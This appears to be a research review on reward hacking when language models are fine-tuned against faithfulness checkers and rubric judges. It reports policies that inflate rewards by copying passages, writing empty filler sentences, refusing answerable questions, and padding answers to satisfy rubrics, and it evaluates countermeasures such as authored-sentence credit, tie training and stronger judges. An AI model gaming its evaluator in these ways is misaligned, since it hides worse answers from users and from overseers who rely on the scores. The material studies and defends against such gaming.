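If s_a is 0.80 and s_c is 0.95, increasing the copied share from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the reward from 0.86 to 0.905, even though the policy's own sentences are no more reliable than before. To get the same gain without copying more, the policy would have to raise s_a to 0.875, which means eliminating more than a third of the unsupported sentences it writes itself.

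s_c exceeded s_a for every model and question set that Pham and colleagues examined before training. On ASQA, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. On ELI5, it rejected 23.9% and 3.0%. Best-of-n selection would favor copying too, since choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers raised the copy share in every case.

Human judgments show the same gap. In RAGTruth's collection of model answers, annotators marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences but only 1.9% of copied ones. The checker is therefore mostly right to accept copied sentences. Part of the problem with FactCC and DAE was that they ranked faithful paraphrases too low, but here even a perfect checker would reward copying as long as the policy makes more mistakes in its own words. The high score for a copied sentence is accurate, but it reflects the reliability of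 the passage rather than the policy's ability to write from it.

### One reward, two different exploits

Pham and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B with plain GRPO, without a KL penalty. The table shows the results on ASQA for this run and for four attempts to limit the damage. Exact match is the percentage of reference short answers that appear in the policy's answer.

| Training | Reward | Copy share (%) | Words | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
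|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, equal copying in each pair | 90.4 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Under plain GRPO, the copy share nearly doubled and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. By the end, 81% of answers contained no authored sentence. The fall in exact match shows that the policy was leaving out correct answers it used to give.

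Copying explains only part of the increase in reward. Before training, the checker accepted about 96% of copied sentences, so an answer made only of typical copied sentences would score about 96, not 98.9. The policy must also have learned to choose the sentences the checker was most likely to accept, and writing only one or two per answer would have made this easier.

Llama-3.1-8B exploited the same reward differently. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its answers shrank from 24 words to fewer than 8. The most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward rose from 87.3 to 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. The forecast of more copying was right for Qwen but wrong for Llama. The Llama run clearly matched the forecast about filler, for which there had been no training run on a scorer like MiniCheck. Each model had only one such run,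 so it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the models or from chance.

### Penalties that moved the problem

The KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level on ASQA, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote shorter answers. It also wrote more sentences that Pham and colleagues call vacuous, which the checker accepts even when given only the question. For a question about a song, "The song was released" is vacuous. Among the authored sentences that the checker accepted, the vacuous share rose from 21.5% to 28.5%. The penalty didn't hold copying down in the two Llama models. The smaller one's copy share, averaged over the five question sets, rose from 40% to 49%.

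Pham and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.04 and argue that no other value would remove the shortcuts. In the formula for the ideal policy, that coefficient multiplies the starting probability of an answer with a reward of 0.905 by a factor about three times as large as for an answer with 0.86. A larger coefficient shrinks this preference but never reverses it. But they didn't test other values, and a stronger penalty might have kept the shortcuts rare enough to be harmless, though with a smaller gain.

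The KL penalty failed here with small errors in the reward that were easy to exploit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward without becoming more useful, despite a KL penalty, if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors aren't rare enough. That weakness doesn't explain this failure, because the share of supported sentences can't exceed 1.

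As a more direct fix, Pham and colleagues subtracted a copy penalty from the reward. The penalty was the answer's copy share multiplied by the gap s_c − s_a measured on the training questions. In the earlier example the gap is 0.15. If copy share equals ρ, the penalized reward is 0.80 at either level of copying, so copying more no longer raises it.

Raising s_a still increases the reward, and refusing to answer is an easy way to raise it. After training, Qwen3.5-9B refused 64.5% of ASQA questions and 95% of ELI5 questions. The vacuous share on ASQA rose to 67.4%, probably in large part because the checker accepted refusals without needing the passages. A language-model judge found that, across all models and question sets, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were to questions that the passages answered at least partly. For example, one question asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings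 in California. The passage states that California doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery, but the smaller Qwen policy replied that the passages didn't give the rate.

The Llama models rarely refused under the copy penalty and mostly shortened their answers instead. All four models had refused about 5% of questions before training, so their initial refusal rates don't explain the difference. The checker may have been more likely to accept the wording of Qwen's refusals.

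DPO increased copying too. In one version, Pham and colleagues trained only on pairs of answers with nearly the same copy share and number of sentences, so the preferred answer was better supported but hardly more copied. The policy's copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. One possible reason is that the checker is also more likely to accept sentences that resemble the source without being copied from it. It accepted 91% of the authored sentences most similar to a passage sentence and 75% of the least similar.

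### How GRPO reinforces copied sentences

GRPO makes the problem worse because it compares whole answers. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows formally that when the reward depends only on the finished answer, every token in it receives the same advantage. GRPO therefore can't single out the part of an answer that earned the reward.

In a group of two answers, answer A might have three supported sentences, one of them copied, and score 1. Answer B might have two supported sentences in the policy's own words and one unsupported sentence, and score 2/3. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so every sentence in A gets an advantage of +1 and every sentence in B gets −1. Training then makes A's copied sentence more likely and B's two supported sentences less likely.

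Pham and colleagues measured how often GRPO would reinforce different kinds of sentences in the untrained models' answers. They call a sentence grounded if it is authored rather than copied, not vacuous, and supported by the passages. Among answers with nonzero advantage, GRPO would have reinforced 75.5% of grounded sentences, 72.0% of copied ones, 58.8% of vacuous ones and 20.7% of unsupported ones. The training signal could therefore steer a policy away from unsupported sentences, but it hardly distinguished copied sentences from grounded ones.

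### Authored-sentence credit

Their alternative, authored-sentence credit (ASC), changes both what earns a reward and what GRPO compares. Each sentence must pass three tests:

1. **Copy.** Less than half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages.
2. **Vacuity.** The checker gives it a probability below 0.5 when it sees the question in place of the passages.
3. **Support.** The checker gives it a probability above 0.5 when it sees the passages.

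A sentence that fails any test gets zero credit. For the others, the credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

credit = 1 + log₂(p)

A sentence that the checker scores at 0.5 gets no credit, one at 0.75 gets 0.58, one at 0.9 gets 0.85, and one at 1 gets full credit. This creates an incentive for the policy to write sentences that the checker accepts with confidence over those that barely pass.

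ASC then pools the sentences from all eight answers to a question, applies GRPO's advantage formula to their credits, and gives each token its sentence's advantage. In the two-answer example, the four grounded sentences would get a credit of 1 if the checker rated them as grounded with full confidence, and the copied and unsupported sentences would get 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. All four grounded sentences, including the two in answer B, get an advantage of about +0.7, and the other two get about −1.4.

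Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence failing any test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative whenever at least one sentence earns credit. But the guarantee depends on the tests, and an unsupported sentence that the checker wrongly accepts can still earn credit. None of the tests covers repetition or relevance, so a policy could in principle restate the same point or add supported sentences that don't help answer the question.

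### What held-out evaluators found

The main experiment compared ASC with the KL penalty alone, the copy penalty, and a "sentence reward" that compares sentences but has no copy or vacuity test. All four methods used the same checker and KL coefficient. Gemma-4-31B, a language model not used in training, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. The table gives averages over the five question sets for Qwen3.5-9B. MiniCheck-Flan-T5, a smaller checker from the same family as the reward checker, counted the supported authored sentences per answer.

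| Training | Authored sentences with errors (%) | Supported authored sentences | Copy share (%) | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 27.9 | 4.9 |
| KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| Copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 0.2 |

The copy penalty produced by far the lowest error rate because the policy hardly answered anything. Separating authored from copied sentences therefore isn't enough, because a policy can also lower its error rate by leaving out difficult sentences. Across the 20 combinations, ASC reduced the error rate by a median of 38%, compared with 31% to 36% for the other methods. Its larger advantage is that it lowered copying, vacuous sentences and refusals in every combination, while raising the number of supported authored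 sentences by a median of 46%.

That last figure overstates how much more a reader learns. Some of the new authored sentences replace sentences the model would previously have copied, and the larger Qwen model's answers grew by only 12%. On the three question sets with reference answers, ASC covered 46.8% of the key points, up from 45.0%. Its answer to the California question explains the tax rules correctly but ends with a sentence about choosing between a cash payout and an annuity, which wasn't part of the question. Chen and colleagues' policy also added correct but irrelevant statements, to a much greater extent.

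Two language-model judges compared whole answers under a rubric that neither rewarded nor penalized quotation. Counting a tie as half a win, ASC won 51.0% and 49.1% of comparisons with the untrained model, which is effectively a draw. The sentence reward came close to a draw, at 49.5% and 48.0%. The policies trained with a KL penalty won about 43%, and those trained with a copy penalty won 35% and 31%. A developer who doesn't mind copying would therefore lose little by choosing the sentence reward, which is simpler than ASC.

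Pham and colleagues also had two annotators check sentences without knowing which model had written them. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, the annotators read one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from the ASC version. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of ASC's. That is a reduction of a quarter, compared with more than a third by Gemma's verdicts for the same model and question set. The improvement is real, but the automatic judge may overstate it. The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers from ASC and the untrained model. They preferred ASC in 22, the untrained model in 12, and neither in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. They preferred ASC to the KL-penalty policy by 28 to 14.

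ASC did worse on questions where refusing was correct. The untrained models refused mostly when the passages lacked the answer. ASC gives no credit for a justified refusal, and the trained policies answered most of these questions. The judge usually preferred the original refusal, and ASC won 32% of these comparisons. Adding a separate reward for justified refusals might fix this, but Pham and colleagues didn't try it.

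### Removing the tests, and trying to evade them

To see which parts of ASC matter, the researchers changed one part at a time and retrained Qwen3.5-9B. The error rates below are averages over the five question sets.

| Version | Errors (%) | Supported authored sentences | Copy share (%) | Vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| No copy test | 2.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
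| No vacuity test | 4.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| Whole-answer advantage | 4.0 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| Full credit for any accepted sentence | 3.5 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |

Without the copy test, copying rose above the untrained model's 28.1%, even though GRPO was now comparing sentences. So comparing sentences doesn't prevent copying unless copied sentences get no credit. Comparing whole answers with the tests still in place kept copying below the original level but raised the error rate. The other differences may be due to chance, because two runs of full ASC with different random seeds had average error rates of 3.1% and 2.7%.

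With a fixed cutoff, a policy could pass the copy test by copying just under half of each sentence. Pham and colleagues found no sign of this. Only 9.2% of ASC's authored sentences had a copy share between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 11.3% for the untrained models. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.4 for the evaluation, ASC still had fewer copied sentences than the untrained model in all 20 combinations. The test compares only wording, so changing every fifth word would also defeat it. To look for such near-copies, the researchers measured similarity by the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, allowing gaps. Very close matches became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations.

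These checks cover about 900 training steps on models with at most 9 billion parameters. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, might learn to disguise copied sentences. The baselines and both Llama versions of ASC were each trained only once, so small differences between methods may not replicate.

### The case for deliberate copying

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation. They compared six models' answers to RAGTruth questions and found that the models that copied more had fewer hallucinations, so they train models to copy on purpose. Their main concern is fields such as medicine, where a reader may be unable to judge a paraphrase but can trace a quotation back to its source.

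Long and colleagues generated answers with three prompts that encourage copying. One has the model select sentences from the source and put them in order, another has it add short transitions between them, and the last has a reviewer ask for revisions until the answer copies enough. They compared these with three ordinary answers to the same question. They filtered all the candidates for support, copying, relevance and fluency, and a language model ranked those that remained. Where a reference answer was available, they added it to the best copying answer and added wrong answers to the other copying answers. They then trained the model with DPO on the resulting pairs, which came from only 365 questions.

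The main test was FaithEval, whose passages support answers that contradict common knowledge. A model gets a question right by following the passage. Llama-3.1-8B trained to copy scored 92.6%, compared with 68.1% for the best competing method on that model. Some of this lead comes from the training data, since 241 of its 365 questions came from a part of FaithEval not used for testing. On ConFiQA, a similar dataset not used in training, the same model scored between 72% and 84% on the three subsets, and the best competitor scored between 16% and 50%.

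The added reference answers and the copying prompts both contributed to the gains. When Long and colleagues trained without the reference answers, accuracy often fell close to the untrained model's. Training without the copying prompts also gave worse results than the full method. The model therefore learned which answer to give as well as how to word it.

This copying looks quite different from what plain GRPO produced. With Llama-3-8B, the trained model's answers had a median length of 126 tokens and a coverage of 0.84, so they still had some connecting text and reasoning. Long and colleagues contrast this with "blind copying" by CoCoLex, a method that favors source words during generation. CoCoLex's coverage was 0.99, but its output contained the correct answer only 18% of the time, compared with 37% for their own model.

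An earlier experiment also suggests that quoting more doesn't have to make answers worse. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained models to quote from their pretraining data so that readers could verify the text. For Llama-2-7B, a measure of quoting on long answers rose from 34.9 to 54.5, while adequacy and fluency improved slightly. The evidence that quoting makes answers worse is weaker. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people rate four commercial systems, and those with more accurate citations seemed less useful (a correlation of −0.96). Liu et al. suspect that the accurate systems copied text that was well supported but irrelevant. But with only four systems, almost any other difference between them could explain the pattern.

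Copying works best when a passage directly answers the question and its exact wording matters. It also helps when the model's own knowledge would otherwise override the source. Long and colleagues found a clear limit on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. Training to copy raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75% to 87% on questions where experts had readily agreed on what the text implied, but only from 49% to 51% where they had first disagreed. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the disputed questions fell slightly. Ambiguous evidence may contain no sentence worth copying. Their method also assumes that the passages are sufficient and correct, so the model can repeat any errors they contain.

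Giving credit for sentences the model writes itself, rather than copies, makes more sense when an answer has to combine or explain several passages, as answers on ELI5 and ExpertQA often must. The untrained models copied least and made the most errors on these two sets, so raising the reward through copying does little to improve the writing readers need there.

Pham and colleagues concede that some applications call for verbatim quotation, but their results cast doubt on their claim that a plain faithfulness reward already provides it. One model trained with that reward learned to give 14-word answers that left out much of the correct information, and another learned to write "A film was made." A developer who wants good quotations also has to reward relevance and correct answers, as the copying method did.

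## Evaluator designs compared

Authored-sentence credit is one of several evaluator designs meant to stop a policy from raising its score without doing the task better. Some researchers have tested their designs only on fixed texts, which shows whether a known weakness has shrunk. Others have trained a policy to score well on the evaluator and checked the results independently, which can also show whether the policy found a different weakness.

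| Design | Failure targeted | Test applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker trained to ignore density | Preference for copied text | Fixed summaries only | Ranks good paraphrasers better |
| Judge trained on empty answers | Credit for empty answers | Fixed answers only | Accepts almost none |
| Added pairs of equally good answers | Reliance on a known irrelevant feature | DPO, then pairs in which the feature misleads | More accurate, on artificial tasks |
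| Agreement between two scorers | Mistakes of a single scorer | DPO, then other scorers and a language-model judge | More faithful by the other scorers, usually less preferred overall |
| Reward model with a separate length score | Preference for length | Reinforcement learning, then GPT-4 and people | Better answers at the same length |
| Ensemble of reward models | Mistakes of individual models | Best-of-n and PPO | Helped with preference rewards, hardly with entailment rewards |
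| Claim precision plus a relevance reward | Correct but irrelevant claims | GRPO, then a language-model judge | More precise and slightly preferred |
| Authored-sentence credit | Copying, empty sentences, refusals | GRPO, then other models and people | Less of all three, overall preference about even |
| Stronger rubric judge | Credit for unmet criteria | GRPO, then a panel of three models | Far less false credit, but worse answers overall |
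| KL penalty | Large changes of any kind | Many training runs | Limits drift, good or bad |

### Removing density from a checker

The checker that ignores density comes from Durmus and colleagues, who had found that FactCC and DAE follow copying more closely than they follow human ratings. They trained a small language model, Electra, on FactCC's automatically generated examples and gave it two outputs. One predicts whether the summary is faithful. The other tries to predict the summary's density from the same internal representation. The part of the model that produces this representation, the encoder, learns from a combined loss:

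encoder loss = faithfulness loss − λ × density loss

The density predictor learns to minimize its loss, while the encoder learns to maximize it because of the minus sign. The encoder therefore drops information about density but keeps what it needs to judge faithfulness. This is done by reversing the density predictor's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1, which gives the encoder time to begin learning the main task.

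The next table compares the result with the earlier checkers on the same pairs of summarization systems. The third row is a control that uses Electra and the same training data but no density predictor.

| Checker | Correlation with density | Correct, all pairs (%) | Correct, abstractive faithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.76 | 80.39 | 37.88 |
| FactCC | 0.59 | 78.87 | 38.26 |
| Electra control | not given | 77.85 | 27.70 |
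| Electra, reversed gradient | 0.28 | 85.27 | 59.20 |

In the control, switching to Electra lowered accuracy on the hard pairs, so the reversed gradient accounts for the whole improvement, about 31 points over the control. Accuracy also rose across the full set of pairs, even though density had been a useful guide there. The new checker still misranks about four in ten of the hard pairs.

Durmus and colleagues didn't train a summarizer to score well on this checker, so it is unclear whether the checker could be gamed. The encoder is trained only to keep one particular predictor from recovering density, and a policy might learn to produce another sign of copying that still raises the score. The method also can't remove the legitimate incentive to copy, since copied sentences usually do contain fewer errors.

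### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used a related method to remove length from a reward model, and they did train policies on the result. Their reward model has two outputs, a quality score and a length score. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, as in an ordinary reward model. An additional loss pushes the outputs apart:

length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

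This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with length. Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles to each other. The length score can then capture the labelers' preference for longer answers, and the developers discard that score before reinforcement learning.

Training used 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. The quality score had a rank correlation with length of 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

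The quality score is less separate from length than the correlation suggests. It matched people's preference in 82.4% of pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but in only 45.4% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. The score was therefore higher for the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation and the pair results can both be right because the correlation covers answers to many different prompts, whereas each pair contains two answers to the same prompt. Some of the remaining preference for length may be justified, since the longer answer is often better.

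To test the design in training, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning method. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the original model's. Since GPT-4 also tends to favor long answers, the researchers ran many training configurations and compared the best scores achieved with each reward model at a given average length. At 210 tokens and above, policies trained on the quality score did better, even though the ordinary reward model had more tuning, a length penalty and a cap on extreme rewards. Eight college students compared answers at three matched lengths and preferred the policies trained on the quality score at all three.

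ODIN therefore held up in training against the shortcut it was built for. But to use this method, developers have to know the shortcut in advance and be able to measure it. Copying is a known shortcut and can be measured by density, so the method could be tried on it too. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* targets several shortcuts together, including wordiness, an agreeable tone and flattery of the user's views.

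### Pairs that show what to ignore

Another option is to change the preference data rather than the reward model's design. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyze why models learn shortcuts from preference data. They propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a feature that shouldn't matter.

Their analysis covers DPO with a simple policy that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. Suppose there are only two features, quality and copying. For each pair, subtract the loser's value from the winner's, and scale the features so that the average squared difference is 1. Let q be the average difference in quality, c the average difference in copying, and k the average product of the two differences. As long as score differences stay small, the weights that training reaches are proportional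 to:

weight on quality = (q − k × c) / (1 − k²)

weight on copying = (c − k × q) / (1 − k²)

With q = 0.4, c = 0.3 and k = 0.5, the weights are 0.33 and 0.13, so a unit of copying counts 40% as much as a unit of quality for the policy. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because q, c and k stay the same.

Moya and colleagues identify two causes of the weight on copying. Winners may copy more on average, which makes c positive. Differences in copying may also correlate with differences in quality, so that some of the weight meant for quality goes to copying. The two effects cancel if c equals k × q. In this model, that happens whenever labelers choose by quality alone and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, though Moya and colleagues treat it as a special case. A lasting weight on copying therefore requires something beyond the correlation between copying and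 quality. Realistic examples are labelers who favor copied text for its own sake and aspects of quality that the features don't capture.

Tie training randomly labels one answer in each tied pair as the winner. The loss on a tie is lowest when the model scores both answers equally, so the ties push the weight on copying toward zero. In the example, adding one tie for every ordinary pair cuts that weight from 0.13 to 0.06 and raises the weight on quality from 0.33 to 0.37, if answers typically differ in copying as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs. A unit of copying then adds about 15% as much to the policy's reward as a unit of quality.

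*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels every tie in the direction opposite to the bias, with a weight chosen to cancel the average difference in style. Unlike random labels, this can remove the average bias at the start of training. But it doesn't stop leakage, and it can fail to cancel the bias if the style difference varies between formats, such as multiple-choice and open questions. Random labels are less sensitive to this variation.

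*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels, and the better one depends mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the building's age, go with better hotels in training and with worse ones in the test. In the second, the model should prefer the safer of two answers, which usually has more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The researchers made ties by swapping the seven details in the hotel task and deleting the emojis from the preferred answer in the safety task.

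They also compared two ways of choosing ties. They either picked ties at random or trained a model without ties and picked the ones whose two answers it scored most unequally. The table shows accuracy on the reversed test with 500 ties.

| Task | Random ties (%) | Ties with the largest score gaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 |
| Emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 |

Selection matters because a tie only corrects a preference the model already has. In the simple model, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the two scores. A tie with a gap of 2 produces a correction more than seven times as strong as one with a gap of 0.2, and a tie with no gap produces none.

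These results show that tie training can make a model less dependent on a feature that stops being useful. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because DPO learns from fixed pairs and the policy does not search for new text that scores well. The researchers also knew which features were misleading and could change them without affecting quality. To use ties against copying, someone would have to judge that a copied sentence and a paraphrase are equally faithful and useful.

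The quality of that judgment limits the method. In the comments on a post about the research, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, one of the researchers agrees that ties can't improve a model beyond the best available measure of quality. They can still make it rely less on measures that take less effort. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, for example, a few careful readers could have identified ties between copied and reworded summaries. Training on these ties might have reduced the effect of labelers who only checked for copying, but not the effect of any mistakes by the careful readers.

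### Agreement between two scorers

Ye and colleagues trained summarizers only on summary pairs that SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore ranked the same way. If each scorer picked the more faithful summary 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 58% of pairs and be correct on about 84% of those. Pairs that both scorers rank incorrectly stay in the training data.

Adding the agreement filter to the two scorers raised the final AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5. The comparisons covered four summarizers, two datasets and two ways of generating pairs, all tested by Ye and colleagues. For LLaMA-3.2 on XSum, AlignScore started at 86.1. With pairs from the setting that worked best for this model, training on SBERTScore alone lowered it to 85.0, and training on SummaC-Conv alone raised it to 86.5. Using both scorers raised it to 87.5, and adding the filter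 raised it to 88.7.

The gains also appear with AlignScore and FactCC, two scorers that played no part in the labeling. Both scores rose for all four summarizers on both datasets. On XSum, FactCC's score rose from 65.7 to 83.3 for BART and from 75.1 to 77.4 for LLaMA-3.2. But these evaluators are fairly similar to the ones used in training. AlignScore, like SummaC-Conv, compares parts of the summary with parts of the source, and FactCC favors copied text. If the summarizers had learned to copy more, that might have raised their FactCC scores. The paper reports no measurements of copying and no human ratings.

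When GPT-4o-mini judged overall quality, however, it preferred the original summarizer's output in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On Reddit posts, it also preferred summarizers trained on human preferences, even though that training had lowered AlignScore for all three models tested. The two kinds of evaluator had also disagreed about length in earlier experiments. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to classify errors instead, it found more correct summaries after the summarizers had undergone Ye and colleagues' training. The most likely explanation is that the summaries became more faithful and less detailed.

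Ye and colleagues may have limited some shortcuts by choosing pairs of summaries with similar wording, because the preferred summary then usually couldn't be much longer or more heavily copied than the other. For BART on XSum, pairs with an average similarity of 0.94 raised AlignScore to 86.6, while pairs with a similarity of 0.35 raised it only to 72.0. Copying can still increase with similar pairs, since Pham and colleagues found that it rose even when they matched the amount of copying within each pair.

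The experiment also does not show whether the two scorers would withstand reinforcement learning. In early trials, Ye and colleagues used metric scores directly as rewards and found that training often damaged the model unless both the model and the scorer were large. They avoided this by using DPO.

### A stronger judge for the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the judge's strength matters when the rubric stays the same. In their main runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical or science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

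Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel on answers to 2,000 questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of both. Agreement on these fixed answers correctly predicted which judge would be harder to exploit, since false credit grew during training only with GPT-4o-mini. Training with GPT-OSS-120B raised the medical policy's HealthBench score from 21.4 to 31.6, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 27.7.

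A larger policy didn't make up for the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored the larger policies' answers higher than the smaller policy's, but false credit grew by about as much as before.

The panel also rejected some newly credited criteria under GPT-OSS-120B, but not all of these rejections may reflect reward hacking. On separate sets of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the individual panel members did, so some of the rejections are probably ordinary disagreements between equally good judges. Looking only at newly credited criteria also tends to pick out cases where the training judge has just made a mistake in the policy's favor. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a better test: whether the gap between the training judge and a stronger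 judge grows during training, which a fixed bias in either judge can't cause. That test shows clear evidence of hacking with GPT-4o-mini and little with GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. At regular intervals, they showed the policy the rubric and had it write answers. They then measured how likely those answers were with and without the rubric in the prompt:

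gap = average log-probability per word piece without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is usually negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 training steps of that score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the judge's own score kept rising. The practical benefit was modest. In the medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the last checkpoint instead of the best one lost at most 1.8% of the panel's score, and using the gap to choose the checkpoint reduced this loss to at most 0.13%.

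Wang and colleagues built an agent that audits the training outputs without access to the judge. The agent flagged all six of their hacked runs, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect judges. The review also warns about stronger judges, citing experiments in which policies exploited judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, whatever the judges' size. When the judges did reason, the policies' answers fooled both those judges and the gold judge meant to evaluate the answers.

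### What the rubric left out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

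| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more incorrect claims. The rubrics help explain why, since 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something and only 8.6% to criteria about errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second.

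These rubrics reward content but rarely penalize errors, so a policy can gain by saying more, as it can with many preference rewards. Faithfulness scorers have the opposite problem of pushing a policy to say less.

A stronger judge reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge cut the fall in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the original model won most comparisons with the trained one. The HealthBench score rose, which is consistent with lower overall quality because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight rewards the presence of content. On HealthBench questions, the panel's overall rating without rubrics fell by only 0.24 points, which suggests that the loss depends partly on the type of question.

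The evidence is limited because no people compared the answers and each configuration had only one training run. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate conciseness separately, which may have counted against long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the balance of the rubrics, so they haven't shown that adding penalties would solve the problem. The claim-precision experiments suggest that it might help, since rewarding relevance as well as precision removed most of the irrelevant content.

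The warning sign based on the policy's own probabilities can't detect this failure. It measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can keep improving while the answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

### Why a KL penalty is not a general answer

A KL penalty is attractive as a general safeguard because it needs no list of known shortcuts, but Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then get an enormous reward by giving a few answers that the reward greatly overrates and leaving the rest unchanged.

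Suppose the starting model has a 1/t² chance of writing an answer overrated by at least t points. For answers overrated by at least 10,000 points, that chance is one in 100 million. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01. If it instead uses answers overrated by at least a million points, the gain is at least 1,000 points and the divergence only about 0.02. Because the reward gain grows so much faster than the divergence, no fixed penalty coefficient can prevent the exploit. The policy is no more useful than before, because 99.9% of its answers haven't changed.

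With light-tailed errors, such extreme answers are too rare for this to work. Making them common enough to matter would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, the best policy under a weak enough penalty can be arbitrarily useful. They also searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, since such distributions are common in practice.

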